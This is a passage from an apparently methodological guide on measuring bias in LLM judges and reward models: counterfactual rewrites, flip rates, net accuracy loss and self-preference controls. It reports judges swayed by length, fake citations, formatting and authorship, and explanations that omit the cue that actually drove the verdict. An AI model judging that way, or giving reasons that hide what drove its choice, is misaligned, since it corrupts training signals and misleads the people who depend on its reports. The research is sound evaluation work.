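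The other assumption is that the effects of the cue and of the rewriter's traces are additive, which they may not be. A judge that rewards citations in polished prose may not reward them in a text full of typos. RATE would then measure the cue's effect on answers in the rewriter's style, which could differ from its effect on the original answers.

Some texts can't sensibly be rewritten to include the cue. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, the result included "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". In other cases, GPT-4o answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend reading sample rewrites and revising the instructions before collecting any scores.

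RATE also cannot show whether an edit changed the answer's quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their pairs for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and collected human choices on the same pairs as a useful check. If people also prefer the version with a list, the list may have made the answer better.

### Putting the cue on the better or the worse answer

Without an answer key, a tester can measure how far a cue moves a score but can't tell whether the movement causes errors. The crossed design therefore starts with pairs whose better answer is known. The tester makes three versions of each pair, with the cue on the better answer, on the worse answer or on neither.

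Suppose two judges are each right 75% of the time, averaged over the first two versions:

| Judge | Cue on better answer | Cue on worse answer | Average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75% | 1.25 | −0.76 |
| B | 77% | 73% | 75% | 0.96 | −0.06 |

If the cue is a citation, moving it from the better answer to the worse one lowers A's accuracy by 40 points and B's by only 4. B makes most of its errors regardless of which answer has the citation, which suggests a capability failure or missing evidence. A can usually pick the better answer, but the citation strongly affects its choice.

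The last two columns use the formulas for pairwise comparison, with the cue in place of position. H is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the cited answer when it is better, and F is the share in which it picks the cited answer although it is worse. For A, these are 95% and 45%, so

d′ = (1.64 + 0.13) / √2 = 1.25

c = −½ (1.64 − 0.13) = −0.76

A negative c means a lean towards the cited answer. A has the higher sensitivity of the two, which their equal averages conceal.

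The version without citations is a check on the editing. Under the same bell-curve model, A should get about 81% of those pairs right and B about 75%. Even without assuming that model, if A is distorted towards citations, its accuracy on these pairs should be between 55% and 95%. A result clearly outside this range would suggest that the editing made the pairs easier or harder to judge.

JudgeBiasBench uses only part of this design. For the seven rewritten cues, it compares the original pair with a version in which only the worse answer has the cue. A fall in accuracy could mean that the judge favors the cue, or that the rewriting made the two answers harder to tell apart. Moving the cue to the better answer would distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would then rise if the judge favors the cue but still fall if the rewriting made the answers harder to tell apart.

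### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early crossed test for reward models, with 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising the style of a stronger author. For the general questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and used known answers or software tests to find a right one and a wrong one.

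Each answer has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Comparing every right version with every wrong version fills a nine-cell table, and three accuracy scores are averages over different cells. "Normal" accuracy uses the three cells where the styles match, "easy" accuracy uses those where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy uses those where the wrong answer does.

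In one example, a reward model gave a correct short explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Lengthening the wrong version with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct version.

Two of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested closely resemble the invented judges:

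| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR were about equally accurate when the answers had matching styles. When the more elaborate style moved from the right answer to the wrong one, BTRM's accuracy fell by 56 points while SOLAR's rose by 12, so SOLAR seems to have favored simpler answers.

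Such weaknesses are no longer universal. The reward model with the highest average in 2024 scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons and 96.9% on the normal ones. But training data seems to matter more than the year a model was trained. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a model on an older Skywork dataset and got 70.6% on normal comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones.

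The three styles in RM-Bench also differ in more than style. To make the plain-text versions, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content. In the safety questions, this cut the average length of correct answers from 385 tokens (words or parts of words) to 172. Formatting marks are unlikely to make up more than half of a text, so the versions differ in length and perhaps content too. The third style is a short summary, which can leave out the error that made an answer wrong. The answer key would then no longer apply to that pair.

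### Edits that change quality

Zhou and colleagues describe an edit that changed which answer was better. A user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better answer agreed and asked for a topic. The edit was meant only to make the worse answer look more attractive, but it turned that answer into a useful guide to productive arguments. A judge that prefers the guide is probably right, but without a check, the test would have counted that preference as a distortion.

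Two annotators examined 100 of the rewritten pairs to see how often such mistakes survived the filter. The intended cue was present in 95, and the original order of quality still held in 97. The cue was present least often in the sycophancy pairs (13 of 16), and the order held least often in the formatting pairs (14 of 16). A missing cue makes judges look more robust than they are, and a reversed order makes good judges look biased. The annotators could see which answer people had originally preferred, which may have encouraged them to confirm it. It would be better to test this with raters who see only the edited pair.

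Three reversed pairs in 100 could produce a 3% flip rate in a judge with no distortion, so measuring small effects requires especially clean edits. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a related result for panels of judges. The possible error in their estimate of a panel's response to a cue grows with the flaws in the edits and shrinks as the cue's real effect gets larger.

### Filters that remove the wrong items

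Filtering can fix some of these faults, but it can also make the remaining pairs too easy. Zhou and colleagues filtered two of the five sets, gender and race. Before anyone added a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human labels on 94.8% of the gender pairs and 90.2% of the race pairs, but on only 74.0% to 80.4% in the three unfiltered sets. All five sets came from the same dataset, so the filter probably removed many difficult pairs, along with some whose human labels were doubtful.

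Cues tend to influence a judge most when it is uncertain, so flip rates on the filtered sets may be too low. They are also hard to compare with rates on the unfiltered sets. Applying the same filter to the original pairs in every set would make the rates comparable, though they might still be too low.

A filtering model may also be susceptible to the cue being tested. If a citation leads it to prefer the worse answer, it will disagree with the human label, and the filter will discard a pair on which the cue works.

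The identity sets may show this problem. Adding "I am a woman" to the better answer should rarely make it the worse one, but the filter removed 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs. Much of this must be ordinary disagreement with the human labels, since Claude disagreed on 98 to 130 of the 500 original pairs in each unfiltered set. If Gemini 2.5 Pro disagrees about as often, that leaves several dozen discarded pairs per set unexplained, and the identity statements may have swayed Gemini too.

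One way to test for this is to have the filtering model judge each pair before and after the edit. If it agrees with the label before the edit but not after, a person should inspect the pair, because the edit may have changed the quality or only the filter's preference.

Using a second model as a filter gives limited reassurance. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a separate set of training data, which GPT-4o had both written and checked. Qwen3-235B agreed with GPT-4o's decisions in 83.7% of cases, and they concluded that GPT-4o's bias toward its own work had little effect. But two models that share a bias toward headings and bold type could agree and both be wrong. Shin and Sala instead check automatically whether their edits preserve what they should. A program that compares the numbers in two texts is unaffected by headings, although it will miss a subtle change in meaning. Some of their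 edits, such as adding formatting marks or swapping two answers without changing their wording, need no rewriter.

### Unnatural text

An edit can leave the same answer better and still make it sound strange. A judge that rejects "frustratingly square" may be reacting to the odd phrase rather than to negative sentiment. A control edit that is equally odd but lacks the cue can help show which. For the identity statements, the tester could put "I am left-handed" before the better answer. If this changes as many verdicts as "I am a woman", the judge is probably reacting to irrelevant personal statements rather than to gender.

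## Reading changed verdicts and stated reasons

Once a tester has counterfactual pairs and an answer key, the simplest thing to report is how many verdicts the cue changes. Zhou and colleagues summarise this in JudgeBiasBench as the flip rate, which they call the Bias Sensitivity Rate:

flip rate = (verdicts that go from correct to wrong with the cue) / (verdicts that are correct without it)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and adding citations makes 12 of those 80 verdicts wrong, its flip rate is 15%. The flip rate excludes the other 20 pairs because the judge got them wrong without citations. Including a pair where it already ranked 0.11 above 0.9, for example, would mix inability into a measure of distortion.

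The robustness rate in CALM, a framework by Ye and colleagues, needs no answer key because it counts every unchanged verdict, right or wrong. It therefore rises when a judge repeats an error and falls when the judge corrects one. However, CALM also includes a control that JudgeBiasBench lacks, the consistency rate, which measures how often the verdict stays the same when the original comparison is repeated without a cue.

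### Results for 18 overseers

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven judges and seven reward models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are for an older generation of models. The judges' overall flip rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically for judging. The reward models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%, but were measured on only nine of the twelve cues.

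Flip rates differ widely between cues, which the overall rates don't show. Claude's flip rate was 3.1% for citations and 22.1% for attractive formatting. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 66.0% for length. One reward model, built on Llama 3.1, reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts when the better answer began with a statement of the writer's race. Some of those reversals may be a reaction to an out-of-place personal remark.

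Accuracy on the original pairs predicts the flip rate poorly. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but their flip rates were 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose models resist cues better than models trained to judge. The difference may be mostly due to size, since the specialised judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Among models of about that size, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had flip rates of 22.2% and 26.9%, and the best specialised judge, Selene, had 23.9%.

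### Flips in both directions

The flip rate counts only the verdicts that the edit made worse. Zhou and colleagues also report how many it made better. Let b be the number of verdicts that went from correct to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to correct, and N the number of pairs. Then

net loss of accuracy = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

For five of the overseers, this gives:

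| Overseer | Flip rate | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 (20.1 to 22.9) |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 (3.8 to 6.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.2) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 (0.0 to 3.0) |

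Nine in ten of GPT-3.5-Turbo's changed verdicts went from correct to wrong, and the cues lowered its accuracy from 69.1% to 47.6%, slightly below chance. Claude had a flip rate of 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Kimi K2 had a slightly higher flip rate than DeepSeek-R1 but lost less than half as much accuracy. Neither the flip rate nor the robustness rate reveals these differences in lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 kept 85.2% of its verdicts and Claude kept 85.0%, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than twice as much accuracy.

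Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the flips in the two directions are equally common:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

This gives about 778 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 12.5 for Claude (p < .001) and 3.6 for the Skywork reward model (p = .056). They conclude that the lower accuracy reflects systematic bias rather than random noise for almost all the overseers. Claude's losses outnumber its gains by more than chance would explain, but that doesn't mean all 384 of its flips to wrong are distortions. For the Skywork model, the test leaves open whether there was any net effect.

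Every edit in JudgeBiasBench should make the worse answer more attractive or the better one less so. A judge that changed its verdicts only by following these cues would never go from wrong to correct. But 291 of Claude's verdicts changed from wrong to correct, or 40% of its original errors. For the Skywork model, the share was 48%.

Chance can explain some of the judges' flips. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs reliably right and 10 reliably wrong, and guesses on the remaining 20. It will be right about 80 times. If it judges the same pairs again with no cue, about 5 of its 10 correct guesses will turn out wrong, and about 5 of its 10 wrong guesses will turn out right. Its flip rate will then be 5/80, or about 6%. Chance flips go in both directions about equally often, however accurate the judge is, so they largely cancel out in the net loss.

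The reward model's 243 corrections must come almost entirely from the edits, because the model calculates a score and doesn't choose words at random. A rewriter told to change only the tone may also have repaired a clumsy sentence in the better answer. The filter that removed faulty edits may have contributed too, because it favoured edits that happened to make the better answer easier to spot.

Some cues may also make the judge rate an answer lower. Ye and colleagues found that emotional language in the worse answer tended to raise judges' accuracy, while the same language in the better answer tended to lower it. Penalizing emotional language is as much a distortion as rewarding it. But if a test adds such language only to the worse answer, the penalty corrects wrong verdicts, and the flip rate doesn't count these corrections.

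The net loss has a similar weakness because opposite effects cancel out. The totals above also pool up to twelve cues, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. It is therefore best to report both directions separately for each cue.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests judges on passages with and without added noise. The judges decide whether each passage is biased and, if so, towards which side. The study counts changes from "neutral" to "biased" separately from the reverse, and uses a statistical test to check whether the two are equally common. According to the paper, comparing each judge with its own verdict on the clean text removes the judge's ordinary inconsistency. This seems too optimistic. The comparison does remove lasting disagreements between judges, but a single clean verdict is partly a matter of chance, and some verdicts would have changed even without the noise.

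### What to report beside the flip rate

A direct way to measure the effect of chance is to run the original pairs again. CALM does this, and subtracting its two rates from 100% gives the share of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Same pair again | Invented citation added | Claimed majority added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 39.0% |
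| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 36.2% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict in about 15% of cases in the citation test, more than Claude 3.5. But the first column shows that it changed almost as many verdicts when nothing had changed, so there is little sign that the citations affected it, though the claimed majority clearly did. Ye and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, which probably made them less stable than they would be at zero. The citation and majority tests used only 150 pairs each, so differences of a few points mean little.

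With an answer key, the tester can calculate a flip rate for the repeated run and subtract it from the flip rate with the cue. In the invented example, a judge with a flip rate of 6% on repetition and 15% with citations would have an excess of 9 points. The excess estimates the cue's effect better than the 15% does, but it still includes any side effects of the rewriting. To remove those too, the tester can compare two rewrites, one with the cue and one without, as RATE does.

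One repetition may not be enough, and Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Ayyagari found that flips at temperature zero were concentrated on a minority of comparisons. On the items where Gemini 2.5 Pro ever changed its verdict, it flipped about 40% of its verdicts. These are close calls, so a cue probably has the most influence on them. The software that reads the verdicts also needs checking. In an early version of the experiment, it could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies until Ayyagari forced the model to answer in a fixed format. If a tester counts unreadable replies as wrong, and the cue makes them more common, a formatting problem will look like a distortion.

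For a reward model, the tester can also report the margin, the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one. A cue can shrink the margin without reversing the order, so the margin can show effects that the flip rate misses. All seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench had smaller average margins after the edits. The margin fell 7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, from 9.15 to 8.54, and 45% for GRM, another Llama-based reward model, from 3.77 to 2.06. The percentages are easier to compare than the raw differences because each model has its own scale. Rewriting might also shrink a margin by making both answers sound alike, so margins need the same control as flips.

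Finally, a confidence interval shows only the uncertainty that its formula covers. The 95% interval for Claude's flip rate, 9.3% to 11.2%, reflects the limited number of pairs but not flawed edits or chance flips. Those two problems could put the cue's true effect well outside the interval, and adding more pairs of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting for either problem.

### The pairs that the judge first got wrong

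Excluding pairs the judge got wrong before editing keeps many capability failures out of the flip rate, but it can also exclude distortions. The original pairs in JudgeBiasBench are ordinary answers, and some of the worse ones were already longer or more confident in tone. A judge that favours confident answers may get such a pair wrong before anyone edits it. The flip rate then excludes the pair, although it is a good example of the distortion. More of these pairs are excluded the more a judge favours confidence, so the flip rate may understate the distortion most for the judges with the strongest bias. Comparing versions with and without the cue, instead of an edited version with the original, would avoid this.

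The exclusion also means that each judge's flip rate covers a different set of pairs, with 3,777 for Claude and 2,406 for JudgeLM-7B, an older specialised judge. JudgeLM was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so many of its correct verdicts were probably lucky. A judge that always guessed would flip about 50% of the time without any distortion. JudgeLM's flip rate of 31.6% is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 35.2%, but its net loss was 10.7 points, about half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21.5. When comparing two judges, it helps to also report the flip rate on pairs that both got right without the cue, preferably in several runs.

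### Reasons that leave out the cue

Most judges can explain their verdicts, but their explanations rarely mention the cues that sway them. Reading explanations is still much easier than building controlled pairs, and a tester would have a good lead if a judge wrote that it preferred an answer because an expert had written it.

*The Silent Judge* labelled paired answers with a supposed date or author. It asked two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose between the answers and briefly give a reason, then counted how many reasons cited the label. Half of the pairs were explanations for laypeople from the forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") and half were short stories. The dates strongly affected GPT-4o's choices between explanations, but neither judge cited a label in any of its reasons. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

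*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, 10% of the reasons mentioned the label for the explanations and 2% for the stories, although the labels had a larger average effect on the stories. The averages hide a wide range. In this table, the shift is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first answer when the labels were swapped:

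| Judge | Label and text | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date, explanations | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, explanations | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity, explanations | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended heavily on the date, but the date never appeared in its stated reasons. Ethnicity labels appeared in many stated reasons but barely changed the choices. So whether the stated reasons mention a factor doesn't show whether it influenced the choice.

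The share of mentions covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, so a judge that always disclosed the label's influence could still score well below 100%. But for Qwen3-235B and the education label, a shift of 74 points means that the verdict changed on at least 74% of the pairs when the labels were swapped. Even if every mention fell on one of those pairs, the judge would have disclosed the label in fewer than one in five of them. The shift is also a net figure, so it could be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A mention may also be a dismissal, such as a statement that the author's ethnicity is irrelevant.

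The reply format may partly explain what the judges' stated reasons omit. Both studies asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not influence the choice. They also asked for a short reason and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which may have encouraged it to write about those. Reasoning written before the verdict might reveal more, but these experiments did not examine it.

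Models can often spot such cues when asked. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for sources of bias in judging prompts. Both models identified the invented authority in 84% of cases, and they found the claimed majority in 100% and 92% of cases respectively. Ye and colleagues also describe a judge that openly favoured an answer because of its fake citation. Asking a model to search the prompt for cues is therefore probably more useful than waiting for its explanations to mention them, although finding a cue does not show that it affected the verdict.

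A cue can also change the reason while the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a test for this with pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program that copies sentences from the source. The judge sees each pair with no labels, with correct labels, with the labels reversed, and with an impressive but uninformative badge. For pairs where the verdict stays the same, the test measures how far the explanation moves:

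drift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

A drift of 0 means the explanations are the same by this measure, and 1 means they are as different as possible. Tapwal and colleagues report that the labels and badges substantially changed the explanations. A repeated run without labels is a useful baseline here too, since a judge seldom words an explanation the same way twice.

### Correct verdicts for unsound reasons

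An accuracy score counts a judge's verdict as correct even if the judge picked the right answer because it has a bulleted list. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They studied generative reward models, which are judges that write an analysis before choosing and supply rewards for training. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge picks the better reply, which is sympathetic, but picks it because its list format is easy to scan.

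Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair. On HelpSteer3, it combined human annotators' comments. On two other benchmarks, it had only the correct label and had to work out a justification. It then identified the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation contained them. Lai and colleagues classed a correct verdict as spuriously correct if the explanation missed these points.

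Two of the judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound explanations, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. If only correct verdicts with sound explanations count, their scores drop to 30.6% and 44.5%. When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same small language model, the reward rose in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

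Across the judges used for training, the score that required a sound explanation correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' later performance, compared with 0.37 for plain accuracy. These figures come from only about seven judges, so a single collapse could account for much of the difference. But another experiment points the same way. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to judge and rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of unsound explanations also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

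Newer and larger models did much better. On HelpSteer3, the rate of unsound explanations was 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had an obvious advantage because it also wrote the references and graded the explanations.

In this test, an explanation counts as "unsound" if it doesn't match the reference, even if it isn't a bad explanation. Vague explanations fail under the grading instructions, and a judge may have a valid reason that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues compared the grading with human judgments on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But the human graders also compared the explanations with the references, so the check doesn't show that the references were right.

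If judges leave out the labels that sway them, a judge that cites a bulleted list may not have relied on the list either. It might have chosen the sympathetic reply because it was sympathetic and explained the choice badly. The 59.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often RRM-32B was distorted. An unsound explanation can still suggest which cue to test. The tester can rewrite the bulleted list as plain sentences with the same content and see whether the judge still prefers that reply. This test is especially useful for correct verdicts, because an ordinary error analysis would never examine them.

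Reward models usually give scores without reasons, so some researchers look for the cause of a score in the model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate features. The researchers reworded answers until the reward model's preference reversed, then trained a classifier to tell reworded pairs from the originals. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the features and 50.9% with the raw activity. But it may have learned to recognise rewording in general, and a fairer test would include reworded pairs on which the preference did not change. Suppressing the suspicious features corrected only 29.5% of the reversed preferences and made 14.2% of the verdicts on the original pairs wrong, so those features also carried useful information. In *reward-lens*,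 Nadaf (2026) found that the components that seemed to contribute most to the score in two reward models were not the ones that mattered most when their activity was swapped between the better and the worse answer. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. The comparison used only three pairs per model, but it suggests that internal evidence, like a written reason, needs an intervention to confirm it.

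## Separating the two causes when they occur together

Cues tend to sway a judge most where its knowledge is weakest, so capability failures and distortions often occur on the same items. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied this using a cue unrelated to the item, the model's own earlier verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations on items where the model's answer had varied across ten fresh runs, and 0.15 where it had always been the same. Part of that gap may arise because an item that already gets "no" in all ten runs can't get it more often, so one of the two histories can't shift it further.

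A similar pattern appears across judges. Among the eight that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, more accurate judges reversed fewer verdicts when the responses swapped positions (the correlation between accuracy and reversal rate was −0.96). The smallest Qwen3 model reversed 32% of its verdicts, while the more accurate MiniMax models reversed 12% to 15%. Yang and colleagues call this an association rather than a mechanism, since better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent.

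### Self-preference and the questions a judge gets wrong

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models or people. It is a useful example because the cue, authorship, is inherently linked to what the judge doesn't know.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Strong favouritism could produce this gap, but a judge that had no information about authorship could also show it. The second group consists of questions on which GPT-4 had given the worse answer, and a model that gave a worse answer may lack the knowledge to identify what is wrong with it.

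Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues set out to remove this confound in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They first split the measured bias into two parts. Let W be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than its opponent's, and V the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer. V is made up of votes it deserves and votes it doesn't:

V = W × V(own answer better) + (1 − W) × V(own answer worse)

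Subtracting W gives the bias:

V − W = (1 − W) × V(own answer worse) − W × [1 − V(own answer better)]

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's own answers are better on 40% of questions, and the judge votes by tossing a coin. It gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percentage points of unearned credit and fails to recognise 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 points of merit. The difference gives it a bias of 10 points, even though random voting doesn't favour either side's answers.

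### Another model's wrong answer as the control

The remedy is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In the bookshop problem, the correct total is $280. Suppose the judge had answered $295 and votes for that answer over the correct one 60% of the time. When the alternative is another model's $115, the judge votes for it 45% of the time. So 45 of the 60 percentage points have nothing to do with authorship, and only the remaining 15 could be self-preference.

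For each question x that the judge got wrong, the difference is

Δ(x) = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

with the same opponent's answer on the other side both times. If several other models also lost to that opponent, Roytburg and colleagues average over them. They show each pair in both orders. In open-ended tasks "wrong" means that a panel of other models rated the answer below the opponent's. A paired t-test then checks whether the mean difference over N cases is above zero:

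t = mean(Δ) / √(variance(Δ) / N)

The pairing matters because a hard question raises both probabilities, and the subtraction removes what they share.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the designs of four earlier studies of self-preference, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control matched 89.6% of the self-preference measured without it. Individual judges differ a great deal, as these rows show:

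| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics (MATH500) | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
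| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Without the control, Llama-3.2-3B would seem to favour itself in 30.6% of the cases where it shouldn't. But it accepted other models' wrong answers even more often, so its problem is often failing to spot wrong mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, 34 of the 54 points are unrelated to whose answer it was. The remaining 20 points are statistically significant (p < .001), but they are based on only 20 cases because the model seldom gets these problems wrong.

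Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still had a significant remainder and 21 had a remainder of zero or less. Bias may still be present when the remainder is no longer significant. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had a remainder of 9.4 points on MATH500 that just missed significance (p = .051) with 29 cases.

The 89.6% figure matches a simple average of the percentage reductions in each row, excluding the news summaries. The reduction exceeds 100% when a judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, and these rows offset others where much of the self-preference remains. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The broad conclusion still holds, but the average is a poor guide to any one judge.

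A more important limit for diagnosis is that the control separates authorship from everything else, including other distortions. If a judge favours long answers and both wrong answers are long, the subtraction removes that bias along with the judge's ignorance. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the matched part to the judge's uncertainty, citing their finding that judges which were uncertain about their own wrong answers were about equally uncertain about other models' (a correlation of 0.85). This fits their account, but it doesn't rule out a length bias that applies to every model's answers. To call the matched part a capability failure, a tester should also show that the judge has a low d′ on these questions when length and style are equal.

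### Whether the wrong answers are equally wrong

In the bookshop example, $295 is a better wrong answer than $115 because its subtotals are right and only the final addition is wrong. Even a judge with no self-preference might be less likely to reject it. The method assumes that such differences even out. The remainder overstates self-preference if other models' wrong answers are generally worse than the judge's, and understates it if they are generally better.

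GPT-4's summaries may be an example of the second problem. The comparison summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. They had lost to the same opponents as GPT-4's, but perhaps only narrowly. This might explain why GPT-4 preferred them to its own by 18 points, so the negative result is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. The judges' win rates were about equal to those of the models that replaced them, and the two correlated at 0.85. This is good evidence that the matching works on average, but weak evidence that it works for any one pair of answers. Leaving out models from the judge's own family or changing the number of comparison answers per question made little difference.

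They also tried two stricter kinds of matching on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. One used only comparison answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. These are the average remainders, in percentage points, for four of the eleven judges:

| Judge | All comparison answers | Same wrong result | Two closest models |
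|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold whichever matching method they use. That seems right for the two large Qwen models and Llama-3.3-70B, whose remainders stay positive under every method. But Llama-3.3-70B's remainder varies sixfold in size, and the remainder changes sign for four of the eleven judges, including Gemma-2-27B.

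The "same wrong result" column is the most useful one for telling the two causes apart. A judge that once added the subtotals up to $295 may do so again while grading, and will then prefer $295 to both $280 and $115, regardless of who wrote each answer. Repeating a mistake is a capability failure, but the basic control leaves part of its effect in the remainder because other models often make different mistakes. When both wrong answers say $295, only the working and the wording differ, so a repeated mistake can't easily explain the 8 to 13 points that the three large judges keep under this condition.

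### Gold judges and equal-quality pairs

An older remedy, from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), takes the judge's win rate for its own answers and subtracts the win rate that three stronger models, called gold judges, give the same answers. On 100 questions, the gold judges chose the same answer as human annotators 74% of the time. The subtraction avoids counting deserved wins as bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while its opponent gave them 50.0%. The gold judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen2.5-72B's higher rate was probably deserved.

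The derivation assumes that a judge's score equals the true quality of an answer plus a bias towards its own. It has no term for a judge that can't perceive quality. This matters a lot for small models, as a comparison with the results of Roytburg and colleagues shows. Both studies tested these two models on AlpacaEval against the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | Own win rate minus gold win rate | Votes for own worse answer | Remainder after the control |
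|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 points | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 9.2 points |

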